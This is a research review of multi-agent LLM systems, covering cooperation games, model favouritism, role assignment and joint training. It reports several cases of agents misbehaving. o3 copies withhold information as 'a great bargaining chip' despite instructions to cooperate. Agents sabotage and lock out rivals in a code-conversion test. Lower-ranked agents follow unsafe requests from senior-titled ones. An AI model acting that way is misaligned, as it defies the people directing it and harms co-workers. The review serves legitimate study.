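The effect of the manager title is separate from that of a capability gap, because a prompt can give the title to either a strong or a weak model. It also differs from the effect of a role that develops over repeated interaction. If an experimenter always makes the stronger model the manager, the results cannot show whether its partner responds to better arguments or to the title. Giving the title to the weaker model in half of the runs would separate the two effects.

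Science News reports that lower-ranking agents were also more likely to follow unsafe requests from those above them. A weak model with a senior title might therefore get a stronger model to follow a request that the stronger model would refuse from an equal.

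## Ability to cooperate and willingness to cooperate

An agent may fail to share a fact its partner needs because it overlooked the request, or because it read the request and withheld the fact. A more skilled model should overlook fewer requests, but it will not necessarily be more willing to answer them, so it can cooperate poorly even on tasks it can easily do.

### Sharing information at no cost

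Yadav and colleagues built a game in which agents can help each other easily and lose nothing by it. Ten agents work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with ten that no other agent has. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces picked at random from the 100. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as many times as it likes. A public directory lists who holds each piece. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy.

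Each agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue. The game credits the $10,000 for each task to the agent that submits it, and a board shows every agent's revenue. Sending a piece to a partner raises the group's revenue but leaves the sender's own revenue unchanged. A purely selfish agent would therefore have no reason either to help or to refuse, while an agent that followed its instructions would always help.

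The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks (10 × 2 × 10). A simple program that followed this policy finished 204, which serves as the ceiling.

The researchers tested eight models from 2025 in groups of ten copies of the same model. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the ceiling, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. A stronger model can therefore do much worse than a weaker one, and a difference between developers can't explain this result because OpenAI made both. Across all eight models, the correlation between Arena Elo and group performance was only 0.16 (R² = 0.025). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the results don't establish that capability and cooperation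 are unrelated in general.

### Separating the two failures

To find out why groups did badly, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, and the agents decided whether to answer, so a low score should indicate unwillingness to share. In the other, the program truthfully answered every request, and the agents decided what to ask for, so a low score should indicate a lack of skill. The agents submitted their own tasks in both versions. The table shows tasks finished as a percentage of the ceiling.

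| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

When sharing was automated, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to request the right things and submit at the right time. When requests were automated, it reached only 15%, because its copies often did not share with one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered most requests but was bad at making them.

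The agents' private notes support this explanation for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what causes its actions, but here the notes match the actions.

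The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to share is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues also class it that way. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over the requests. That change removes work from the agents, so unwillingness alone shouldn't make the score fall. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained language about withholding or leverage. It also submitted 61% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces, compared with 95% in the ordinary game. The program sent many requests every round, which may have overwhelmed the model. If so, this version of the game measures the ability to handle many messages as well as willingness to share. Even o3 left more than half of its completed tasks unsubmitted in this version, so unwillingness may not explain all of o3's shortfall.

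In some settings, o3 is willing to cooperate. In the maze experiment, it was by far the better partner for GPT-4.1-mini. Both agents reach the goal of a maze or neither does, whereas the information game scores each agent separately. How a task divides credit may therefore affect how willing a model is to help. *More at Stake* (2026) found that models' cooperation in repeated games changed with the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt, and warns against treating cooperation as a fixed trait of a model.

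### Remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the ordinary game. The first explicitly instructed agents to request everything they needed, send information to those who asked, and submit tasks immediately. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it shared, which gave even a selfish agent a reason to help. The third hid the revenue board, other public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, in case comparison with others was making them competitive. The table again shows results as a percentage of the ceiling.

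| Model | Ordinary game | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

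The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, while the protocol raised it by 83%, as one would expect of a model that can share but often doesn't. Yadav and colleagues conclude more generally that bonuses help unwilling models and protocols help unskilled ones, but the other results fit this less well. GPT-5-mini's results were almost the same as o3's when the researchers automated each half of the exchange, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was bad at making requests, gained little from a protocol that told it to request everything.

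Part of the difficulty is that the protocol both explains how to play well and turns a general instruction to cooperate into a direct order to share. The order may have helped GPT-5-mini more than the explanation did. An owner can reasonably try the protocol first, since it costs almost nothing and did not lower any model's average.

Other failures may need a change to the scaffold. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user but shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. Preventing agents from placing the order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities helped.

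### One unwilling agent in a mixed group

Every group in the information game was homogeneous, so the results do not show how o3 would behave among nine agents more generous than itself. It might imitate them, or they might stop answering it.

The rules of the game do show how much harm one agent could do. Suppose nine agents follow the best policy and the tenth requests information but never sends any. A task needs none of that agent's ten pieces with probability

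(90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.65

The other 35% of tasks can never be completed, and an agent that receives one cannot get rid of it. Each agent has two places for tasks, and each place yields about 1.9 finished tasks (0.65/0.35) before an impossible one fills it. The nine cooperative agents would therefore finish fewer than four tasks each, instead of about 20. The agent that shares nothing would still finish about 20, so the group's total would fall from 204 to roughly 53.

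This is an extreme case, since o3 answered about 60% of requests, but it shows that the results of homogeneous groups may be a poor guide to mixed ones. An unwilling agent grouped with copies of itself suffers because they don't cooperate either. Among willing partners, it could earn the highest revenue in the group while causing most of the group's losses, so an owner who ranked the agents by individual output would keep the wrong one.

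### Cooperation in newer models

In 2026, Anthropic tested several generations of Claude, so differences between developers don't affect the comparison. Groups of up to 80 copies of one model spent 12 hours building a computer game in a shared code repository. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed many changes but failed to merge most of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes, although Sonnet is a lower tier than Opus.

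In another test, three copies of a model were each told to convert the same program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models began to sabotage the other agents' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out for good or the agents never reached a settlement. The strongest models could also lock out their rivals quickly, and often did so before making peace. Greater capability may therefore help agents resolve a conflict, but it also makes them better at fighting one.

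These agents had incompatible instructions, so their hostility came partly from obeying them. Similarly, when an agent is told to look after its own payoff and cooperating would reduce it, a refusal to cooperate comes partly from following instructions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently refuse to cooperate in such dilemmas when they interact only once, whether or not they reason before answering.

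### Expecting the other agent to choose the same way

The best-known of these dilemmas is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, both might get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

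A model might still cooperate with a copy of itself. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) attributes this to the model's expectation that the other player will decide as it does, rather than to loyalty to its own kind. In the experiments, which covered more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, a stranger whose choices matched the model's own elicited as much cooperation as a copy of the model.

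This expectation matters under the payoffs above. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is worth more when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's. A player that considers only what its own choice can cause will defect even against an exact copy.

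In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80% but in none at 100%, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance.

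When the models explained their choices, they mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the welfare of both players, so their cooperation with similar partners came largely from calculation rather than goodwill. They were also easy to mislead. Gemini and Claude models responded even to random similarity scores, and models tended to rate themselves as highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning. A weak or hostile agent could perhaps obtain cooperation just by appearing to reason like its partner.

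These results give a reason to expect mixed groups to cooperate less than homogeneous ones, even when their members are equally capable. If so, credible evidence that two different models decide alike might restore cooperation between them. This would probably work best in pairs, because Kundu and colleagues found that similarity did much less to produce cooperation in games with more than two players.

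Model families also respond differently to the same prompt. Za and colleagues found that an instruction to be "rational" moved families in opposite directions, so giving a mixed group a single prompt may make some members more cooperative and others less. An owner can test for this in advance. Za and colleagues used a model's behaviour in five to ten scenarios to predict its behaviour in new ones, explaining 51% of the variation on average.

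### Favouring a family or a larger model

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examined willingness to help in more realistic work situations. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider another's benefit or harm for its own sake. The tests measure only behaviour that resembles this disposition, such as comforting an agent after a hostile code review or giving up places in a queue for computing time. Whether models have any welfare to protect is a separate, unresolved question.

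Five models each dealt with partners from all five families in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard most often, in 38% of cases on average, compared with 27% to 32% for the others. The ranking depended on the kind of help. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Grok 4.3 almost never offered comfort to a struggling agent it managed or worked alongside, but it gave up its place in a queue more often than any other model. An owner who wants a team to finish its work has more reason to care whether agents give up queue places than whether they offer comfort.

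Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated partners from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse. Averaged over all settings, the differences were at most 13 percentage points, but they could be much larger in individual settings. In a purchasing task where Claude could give resources to another agent, it responded to the partner's name and not to how the partner behaved. A GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Opus 4.8 received resources 51% of the time, while an Opus 4.8 agent labelled as GPT-5.5 received them 15% of the time.

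Claude rarely gave the partner's identity as its reason. Its stated reason was usually efficiency when it shared with a supposed Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused a supposed outsider. It also rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as about equally capable, so a belief that one would use the resources better does not explain the gap in sharing.

A partner's name can create an expectation of similar choices, so Claude may share with a supposed Claude because it expects the same in return. This would fit the finding by Za and colleagues that identity had no effect beyond that expectation. An experiment could separate the effect of expectation from that of identity itself by telling Claude that a partner with its own name usually decides differently.

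The other model's size mattered as well as its family. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design experiments that might be unpleasant for the model being studied, and repeated this with 66 open-weight models as the subject. Claude raised more concerns when the subject had more parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.86. After accounting for size, the subject's score on MMLU, the academic test, had no further predictive value. In one case, Claude reasoned that lying to a model with half a billion parameters "isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

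A small model may therefore get less consideration from Claude even if it is as capable as a larger one. However, the experiments tested other models, so they do not show that Claude shares less with a small teammate. The evidence for bias toward a model family is also limited, because each test involved one partner at a time. The preference could be stronger or disappear in a group with several families.

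### When identical agents make the same choice

Identical agents in the same situation tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so a homogeneous group may not be safer even if models cooperate better with their own kind. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

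The agents also made the same choice when they had many alternatives. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a group that was free to build anything impressive, more than half the agents built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that renders images by simulating light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

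In the most wasteful example, the agents shared a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times per second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Mixing families should help most when the agents only need to make different choices and it hardly matters which choices they make. Different partners broke deadlocks in the experiments on dividing targets. But two families may produce two clusters of identical choices. If half of the 30 agents came from a second family that had a different most common name and was equally likely to repeat it, about nine agents would collide on each name. Avoiding every collision would take 30 different names, which a rule could provide simply by adding each agent's number to the name.

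Mixing models is less likely to help when every agent has the same reason to act badly. Any model told to get its jobs through a crowded queue may send requests more often, whoever trained it. A limit on requests per agent would address this directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, different models might defect at different times, but the first to defect would profit at the others' expense.

Models from different developers can also behave alike. They shared errors in the stock-trading test, and Kundu and colleagues cite research that found similarities across companies in models' creative work, strategic decisions and vulnerability to the same attacks.

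Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, partly because they will run on different models and partly because they will have different backgrounds and information. An owner can create the second kind of variety with a single model by giving its copies different information, roles or starting times. This avoids the favouritism between model families and much of the coordination loss that mixed teams suffered in the survival game. It won't remove errors that come from the model's training. For those, the owner would need a second model known to make different mistakes on the task.

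## Assigning strong and weak models to roles

An owner who runs every agent in a group can choose which model does each job. Owners often have an expensive model plan the work and cheap models carry it out. Several experiments suggest that this greatly reduces costs with little loss of quality, though few of them tried having a cheap model plan for expensive ones. On many tasks, however, a single strong agent does as well as a team.

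### Where errors enter and where a team can catch them

In a typical team, an orchestrator plans the work and assigns subtasks, workers carry them out, and a verifier checks the results. Suppose an investor asks which of two companies grew faster last year. The orchestrator assigns one worker to find Company A's revenue for last year and the year before, a second to find Company B's, and a third to calculate the growth rates. A's revenue rose from $200 million to $230 million, or 15%, and B's rose from $400 million to $440 million, or 10%.

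The first worker runs on a weak model and miscopies A's latest revenue as $203 million. The third worker correctly calculates growth of 1.5% from this figure, so the team concludes that B grew faster. A verifier that checks only the arithmetic will approve the answer, however strong its model is, but one that also opens A's accounts can find the error and send the subtask back.

Mistakes by the orchestrator are harder to catch. If the investor meant growth in profit, the team will answer the wrong question even if the workers follow their instructions perfectly. The verifier can detect this only if it has the investor's original request as well as the orchestrator's plan.

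Checking matters more as the number of subtasks grows. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and the task needs all three, the team succeeds with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Now add a verifier that catches three quarters of the errors and never rejects a correct result, and give each worker one more try. If the second try is independent of the first, each subtask succeeds with probability

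0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.92

and the team succeeds 78% of the time. The owner could get the same result without a verifier by using workers that are right 92% of the time, so the choice depends on which costs less. In practice, a model often repeats its mistake on a second try, which makes the verifier less valuable than this.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how far errors spread in different designs. On its measure, a single agent scores 1. The score rose to 17.2 when several agents worked independently and a final step joined their outputs, but only to 4.4 when an orchestrator checked the workers' results. These figures describe how much extra work the errors caused, and the effect on final results was much smaller. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, a single agent failed 53%, and a team with an orchestrator failed 54%. The orchestrator's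 checks therefore prevented most of the harm from using several agents, but on average the team did no better than a single agent.

### A larger model in charge of smaller ones

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a team that answers factual questions by searching a collection of texts. A verifier decides whether the team has enough evidence. If not, it calls a search agent to find more, and once there is enough, it calls an answer agent to write the reply. In one version, all three roles ran on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. In the other, only the verifier used that model, and the search and answer agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion. The mixed team performed almost as well as the all-7B team, cost 41.8% less and took 31.6% less time.

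Feng and colleagues used market prices of $0.30 per million tokens for the 7B model and $0.06 for the 3B model. If the verifier used a fifth of the tokens, a million tokens would cost the mixed team

0.2 × $0.30 + 0.8 × $0.06 = $0.108

This is 64% less than the $0.30 that the all-7B team would cost. In general, if the verifier uses a share *v* of the tokens, the saving is 0.8 × (1 − *v*). The measured saving of 41.8% corresponds to a verifier that used about 48% of the tokens, assuming both teams used the same total. The number of tokens each role uses is therefore a better basis for estimating the saving than the number of roles that run on the cheap model.

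Feng and colleagues conclude that a stronger model at the top is enough to preserve the quality of the team's decisions. Model choice clearly mattered for at least one role, because a team of only Qwen2.5-3B agents scored 36.9% on the search tests and an all-7B team scored 43.8%. But Feng and colleagues did not report results for a team with a small verifier and large workers, or for one with only Llama agents. The models in the mixed team also differed in family, not just size, so Llama may simply have been good at these two jobs.

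These agents had also trained together by trial and reward, so two models straight from their developers may not work as well. Training a team is difficult when its roles differ. The usual method, called GRPO, has the team attempt each question several times and compares the reward for each attempt with the average for all of them. Suppose the team succeeds in nine of ten attempts, but calls the search agent in only two, one of which fails. The search agent's average reward is then 0.5, while the team's is 0.9. Feng and colleagues show that a gap like this increases the typical squared size of an agent's training updates by a factor of roughly

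(*σ*ₖ² + (*μ*ₖ − *μ*)²) / *σ*²

where *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the team's rewards, and *μ*ₖ and *σ*ₖ² are those for the agent's own steps. In this example, the factor is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6, and such large updates can make training unstable. With the usual method, a team of three separately trained 7B agents learned to avoid calling the search agent and scored only 28.0%. Comparing each agent with its own average raised the score to 43.8%.

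### Cursor's database experiment

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, tried a similar division of labour on a much larger task. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) is the company's own account. Hundreds of agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from 835 pages of documentation. Planners split the goal into smaller and smaller pieces, and workers wrote the code. Cursor scored the result on database tests that the agents had not been told about.

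After four hours, the four model combinations passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all four later reached 100%. Their costs differed much more. The table uses the totals from a Cursor chart described in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
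| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers accounted for most of the cost difference between the cheapest and most expensive runs, and they used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers under Opus cost $411. The planners in these two runs cost about $1,200 and $900, respectively. Lin argues that only a few decisions in a large project, such as how to divide the work, need a frontier model, and that cheaper models can then follow detailed instructions.

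The two runs with Composer workers show that the planner can also affect the workers' costs. Fable cost about twice as much per token as Opus but used far fewer tokens, so its planning cost slightly less. But its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers, and the whole run cost two thirds more. Lin does not give a reason, but Fable may have left more for the workers to figure out.

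The scaffold made a larger difference to quality than the choice of models. With the same models and an older scaffold, the scores ranged from 11% to 77%. In the Grok 4.5 run with the older scaffold, planners duplicated one another's work and the agents produced more than 70,000 conflicting changes before Cursor paused the run. With the new scaffold, the agents produced fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. An owner who changes the models and the scaffold at the same time could easily credit the wrong one for the result.

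Cursor makes Composer, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Cursor did not test Composer as a planner or pair a cheap planner with expensive workers, so the experiment does not show that the planner had to be a frontier model. Single agents cost $5,153 with Opus 4.8 and $20,057 with Fable 5, but Cursor graded their work only informally, so its quality is hard to compare with that of the teams' work.

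### Planners that misjudge their workers

A planner needs information about what each worker can do to use a mixed team well. In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated kitchen where agents collect ingredients, cook dishes and deliver orders before a deadline. They first compared teams whose workers all ran on the same model. The table shows results for six agents. In the third row, one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose every action for all six. In the last three rows, a planner gave general instructions and the workers chose their own actions.

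| Planner | Worker | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | $26.0 | 1.5 |
| None | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | $5.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98 | $27.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | 77 | $15.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | 30 | $6.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 11 | $2.1 | 5.2 |

When Claude planned for Llama workers, the team completed 79% as many orders as when Claude controlled everything, at 59% of the cost. The choice of model mattered for both planner and workers. GPT-4o-mini workers completed nearly three times as many orders under Claude as under GPT-4o, but still far fewer than Llama workers did under Claude. Orders per dollar can be misleading, because the team with the highest figure completed only 11 orders.

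Amayuelas and colleagues then gave Claude a team of workers that differed in strength. Such teams were generally less efficient, and one Llama and one Qwen worker did better than a team of three that also included GPT-4o-mini. But a stronger worker could improve a weak team. Qwen2.5-32B paired with GPT-4o-mini completed 4.04 orders per dollar, compared with 2.79 for two copies of GPT-4o-mini.

Part of the problem was that Claude struggled to identify weak workers during the game. Efficiency rose when the researchers told it how often each worker's actions had succeeded, especially when the team included weak workers. An owner can provide this information by testing each worker on sample tasks first. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current planner may be better at judging its workers.

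### When one strong agent is enough

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim and colleagues also tested whether a team was worth using. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and computing budget for a given task.

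The single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. When a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. The table compares average scores for a single agent and a team with an orchestrator.

| Task | Single agent | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | 32% |
| Terminal commands | 34% | 28% |
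| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% |

The team was never better when the single agent scored above 45%, but when the agent scored below 45%, the team was clearly better in only one of three cases. The threshold is more useful for ruling teams out than for deciding when to use one. It also has exceptions, since a team of equals that discussed its work scored 66% on office tasks.

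Financial analysis suited a team because its parts are largely separate, so one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a short series of steps that must happen in order. The orchestrator split these steps into unnecessary subtasks, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and the team used its budget on messages.

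On software repair and terminal commands, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. Each score came from only 20 tasks, which weakens this result. A single agent that scored well partly by luck would tend to look better than the team even if the two were equally good. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle. The comparison also gave teams and single agents equal budgets, and an owner willing to pay more for a team might get a better result.

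Newer models fit the general pattern. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%. The two models had the same score on a general index of ability, so no one could have predicted from the index which would gain more from a team.

### A strong orchestrator or strong workers

Most of these teams were homogeneous, but Kim and colleagues also ran 13 mixed teams on web research. Six had an orchestrator and three workers from the same model family but different tiers. The table compares them with teams in which every agent ran on the strong model.

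| Strong and weak model | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

In all three families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator scored higher than weak workers under a strong one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the workers' ability matters more than the orchestrator's, which seems to contradict the usual practice of saving the best model for planning. But each score comes from 100 tasks, so differences of 2 to 5 points could easily be due to chance. The higher-scoring arrangement also had three strong agents instead of one and would usually cost more, so it could suit an owner who wants the highest score but not one who wants the most correct answers per dollar.

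With the OpenAI and Google models, both kinds of mixed team did much worse than the all-strong team. The Claude result is less clear, because the study gives both 32% and 43% as the all-strong team's score. If the lower figure is correct, Claude's better mixed team beat the all-strong team by 10 points.

Mixing model families may have been as harmful as mixing strong and weak models. In the seventh team with an orchestrator, Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 workers. Both are strong models, but the team scored 17%, half the all-GPT-5 team's score. One team is too few to establish a general effect, but the result is a reason to test a mix before using it, even when its models are equally capable.

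Mixing did less harm in the remaining six teams, where three agents discussed the task as equals and voted. These teams scored 2 points higher on average than all-strong teams of the same design. Kim and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the stronger model. Two agents can outvote a weak third, but in the other design every result has to pass through the orchestrator.

### Combining several models' answers

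An owner can also give the same job to several models and have another model combine their answers. *Mixture-of-Agents* (2024) introduced a widely used version that arranges models in layers. Each model reads the previous layer's answers before writing its own. The last model can combine a correct step from one answer with a correct figure from another, which a weighted vote can't do. The design relies on the finding that models tend to write better answers after reading other models' answers, even those from weaker models.

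*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from the best model alone often worked better than combining answers from different models, because adding weaker models lowered the average quality. A mix is more likely to help if each model does the job it is best at.

*X-MAS* (2025) tested 27 models on five functions, including planning, answering and evaluating, across five subject areas to find the best model for each job. Using different models for different functions, without changing the team's design, improved results by up to 8.4% on a maths test when all the models were ordinary chatbots. When the team could also include reasoning models, the improvement reached 47% on harder competition problems. Reasoning models are much better at such problems, so some of the larger gain probably came from adding stronger models rather than from mixing different ones.

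*HieraMAS* (Yao, Li and Shen, 2026) combined both ideas. Each role in its system has several models that propose answers and one that merges them, and the system learns which models to use for each role. The mixes it learned usually paired strong models with weak ones. The table compares these mixes with a team with the same structure whose agents all ran on GPT-5-Mini, the strongest model available to the system.

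| Team | MATH accuracy | MATH cost | MMLU-Redux accuracy | MMLU-Redux cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mix | 96.67% | $1.52 | 95.20% | $1.29 |
| All GPT-5-Mini | 97.78% | $2.56 | 94.40% | $3.92 |

The accuracy figures are consistent with tests of about 90 and 125 questions, so the teams' scores on each test probably differ by a single question. The two teams were about equally accurate, but the mixed team cost 41% less on the maths test and 67% less on the test of academic knowledge.

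The same work shows why an owner should not judge a model only by the team's final result. If one agent makes an error and another corrects it, the final answer is right and both appear to have done well. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent with a wrong answer would get a reward of 0.92 because the team succeeded. Their method also scores the agent's own answer:

reward = *α* × own result + (1 − *α*) × team result

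where *α* sets how much weight the agent's own result gets. This lowers the reward in the example to −0.23. The method works only for roles whose output has a known right answer, so agents that plan or criticise still get the team's reward.

### Training unequal models on one another's attempts

A stronger and a weaker model can also help each other during training and then work separately. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents HACPO, a method for owners who maintain several models, such as a small one for quick replies and a larger one for hard questions. The models attempt the same maths problems, a program checks the answers, and each model learns from its own attempts and those of the others.

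HACPO adjusts for the gap between the models by rescaling the partner's rewards by the ratio of their success rates. Suppose the stronger model is right 80% of the time and the weaker one 40%. A shared average of 60% would make most of the weaker model's attempts look bad and most of the stronger model's look good. To set the weaker model's standard, HACPO instead multiplies the stronger model's rewards by 0.4/0.8, which lowers their average to 40%. For the stronger model, it doubles the weaker model's rewards, so the standard is 80%.

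The same ratio determines how much each model learns from its partner. In this example, the weaker model gives double weight to the stronger model's attempts, and the stronger model gives half weight to the weaker model's. HACPO also reduces the influence of answers that the learning model was very unlikely to write itself, and limits how much a partner's attempts can change that model in one step.

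The table shows average scores on seven maths tests for two versions of Qwen3-4B. They are the same size but were trained differently, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct is the stronger one. GSPO is a standard method in which a model learns only from its own attempts. Here, it used twice as many attempts per model as HACPO did.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 78.9% |
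| GSPO, twice as many attempts | 69.1% | 79.9% |
| HACPO | 75.5% | 81.8% |
| Shared attempts without HACPO's adjustments | 58.3% | 69.1% |

HACPO improved the weaker model's score by 6.4 points more than GSPO did, and the stronger model's by 1.9 points more. The weaker model's gain is smaller when compared with GRPO, which brought that model to 71.7% using only its own attempts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.6% over GSPO across all the combinations they tested, including models of different sizes and families.

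The stronger model can learn from the weaker one because the weaker model sometimes finds a solution that the stronger one missed, and the checking program confirms that it is correct. The weaker model's wrong answers can be useful too. If all of the stronger model's attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, it learns nothing from comparing them. The weaker model's attempts can add the right or wrong answer needed for a comparison.

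Without the adjustments, however, sharing attempts left both models worse than they were before training, and the stronger one lost almost 10 points.

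## Repeated interaction: when a ranking of models persists

When the same agents interact many times, one model may keep finishing ahead of the others because it is better at the task in every round or because its early gains help it win later rounds. Some rankings have lasted for months, but almost no one has tested whether early gains caused them. New models, tools and tasks have often overturned such rankings.

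### Constant advantages and feedback

In a hypothetical example, two agents divide 10 units in each round. If the stronger one always gets 5.5, it holds 55% of the total after one round and after a hundred.

Now suppose the agents start with 11 and 9 units, and what they already hold affects the next division. If they hold *a* and *b*, the first agent gets this share of the next 10 units:

*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

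In round one, it receives 121/202, or about 60%, of the new units, which brings its total to 17.0 of 30 (56.6%). In round two it receives 63%, which brings its total to 23.3 of 40 (58.2%). After ten rounds it holds about 69% of all units, and that share keeps rising toward 100%.

Feedback can preserve a lead without widening it. If shares were proportional to current holdings instead of their squares, the agent that started with 55% would keep getting 55%. An agent that got its first lead by luck would stay ahead, and its results would look like those of an agent with a constant advantage in skill.

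A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the weaker model the larger starting amount. The weaker model will lose its lead if skill decides each round, but keep it if holdings do. Restarting many times from equal holdings also helps, because luck should favour different models in different runs. Final scores from single games are not enough. *SidConArena* (2026), for example, rates models by their final scores in a trading economy. This shows which models tend to finish ahead, but not whether an early lead helped them.

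### Money carried over

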